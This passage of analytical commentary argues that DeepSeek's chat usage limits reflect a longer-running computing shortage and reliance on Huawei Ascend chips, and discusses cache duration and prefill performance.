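The limits aren't evidence that the remote-access rule was hurting DeepSeek either, because they began before the rule. They fit a longer-running shortage of computing power that DeepSeek had described itself. In April it warned that V4's capacity would be limited until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to arrive, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek was therefore already counting on Huawei in April to relieve its shortage, and it was still short of computing power in November.

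DeepSeek's long-term cache lasts three to seven days, according to a DeepSeek article cited by 钛媒体. The two versions of the block on old conversations cover the same range. This makes it more likely that DeepSeek wanted to avoid repeating prefill, the stage in which Ascend chips are furthest behind Nvidia's.

DeepSeek had not restored unlimited free chat by early December, which may mean that production of Ascend chips is still a problem. But DeepSeek may also have chosen to use its new Ascends for paying customers or training. The number of 950DTs Huawei has delivered to DeepSeek would be better evidence, but neither company has published it.
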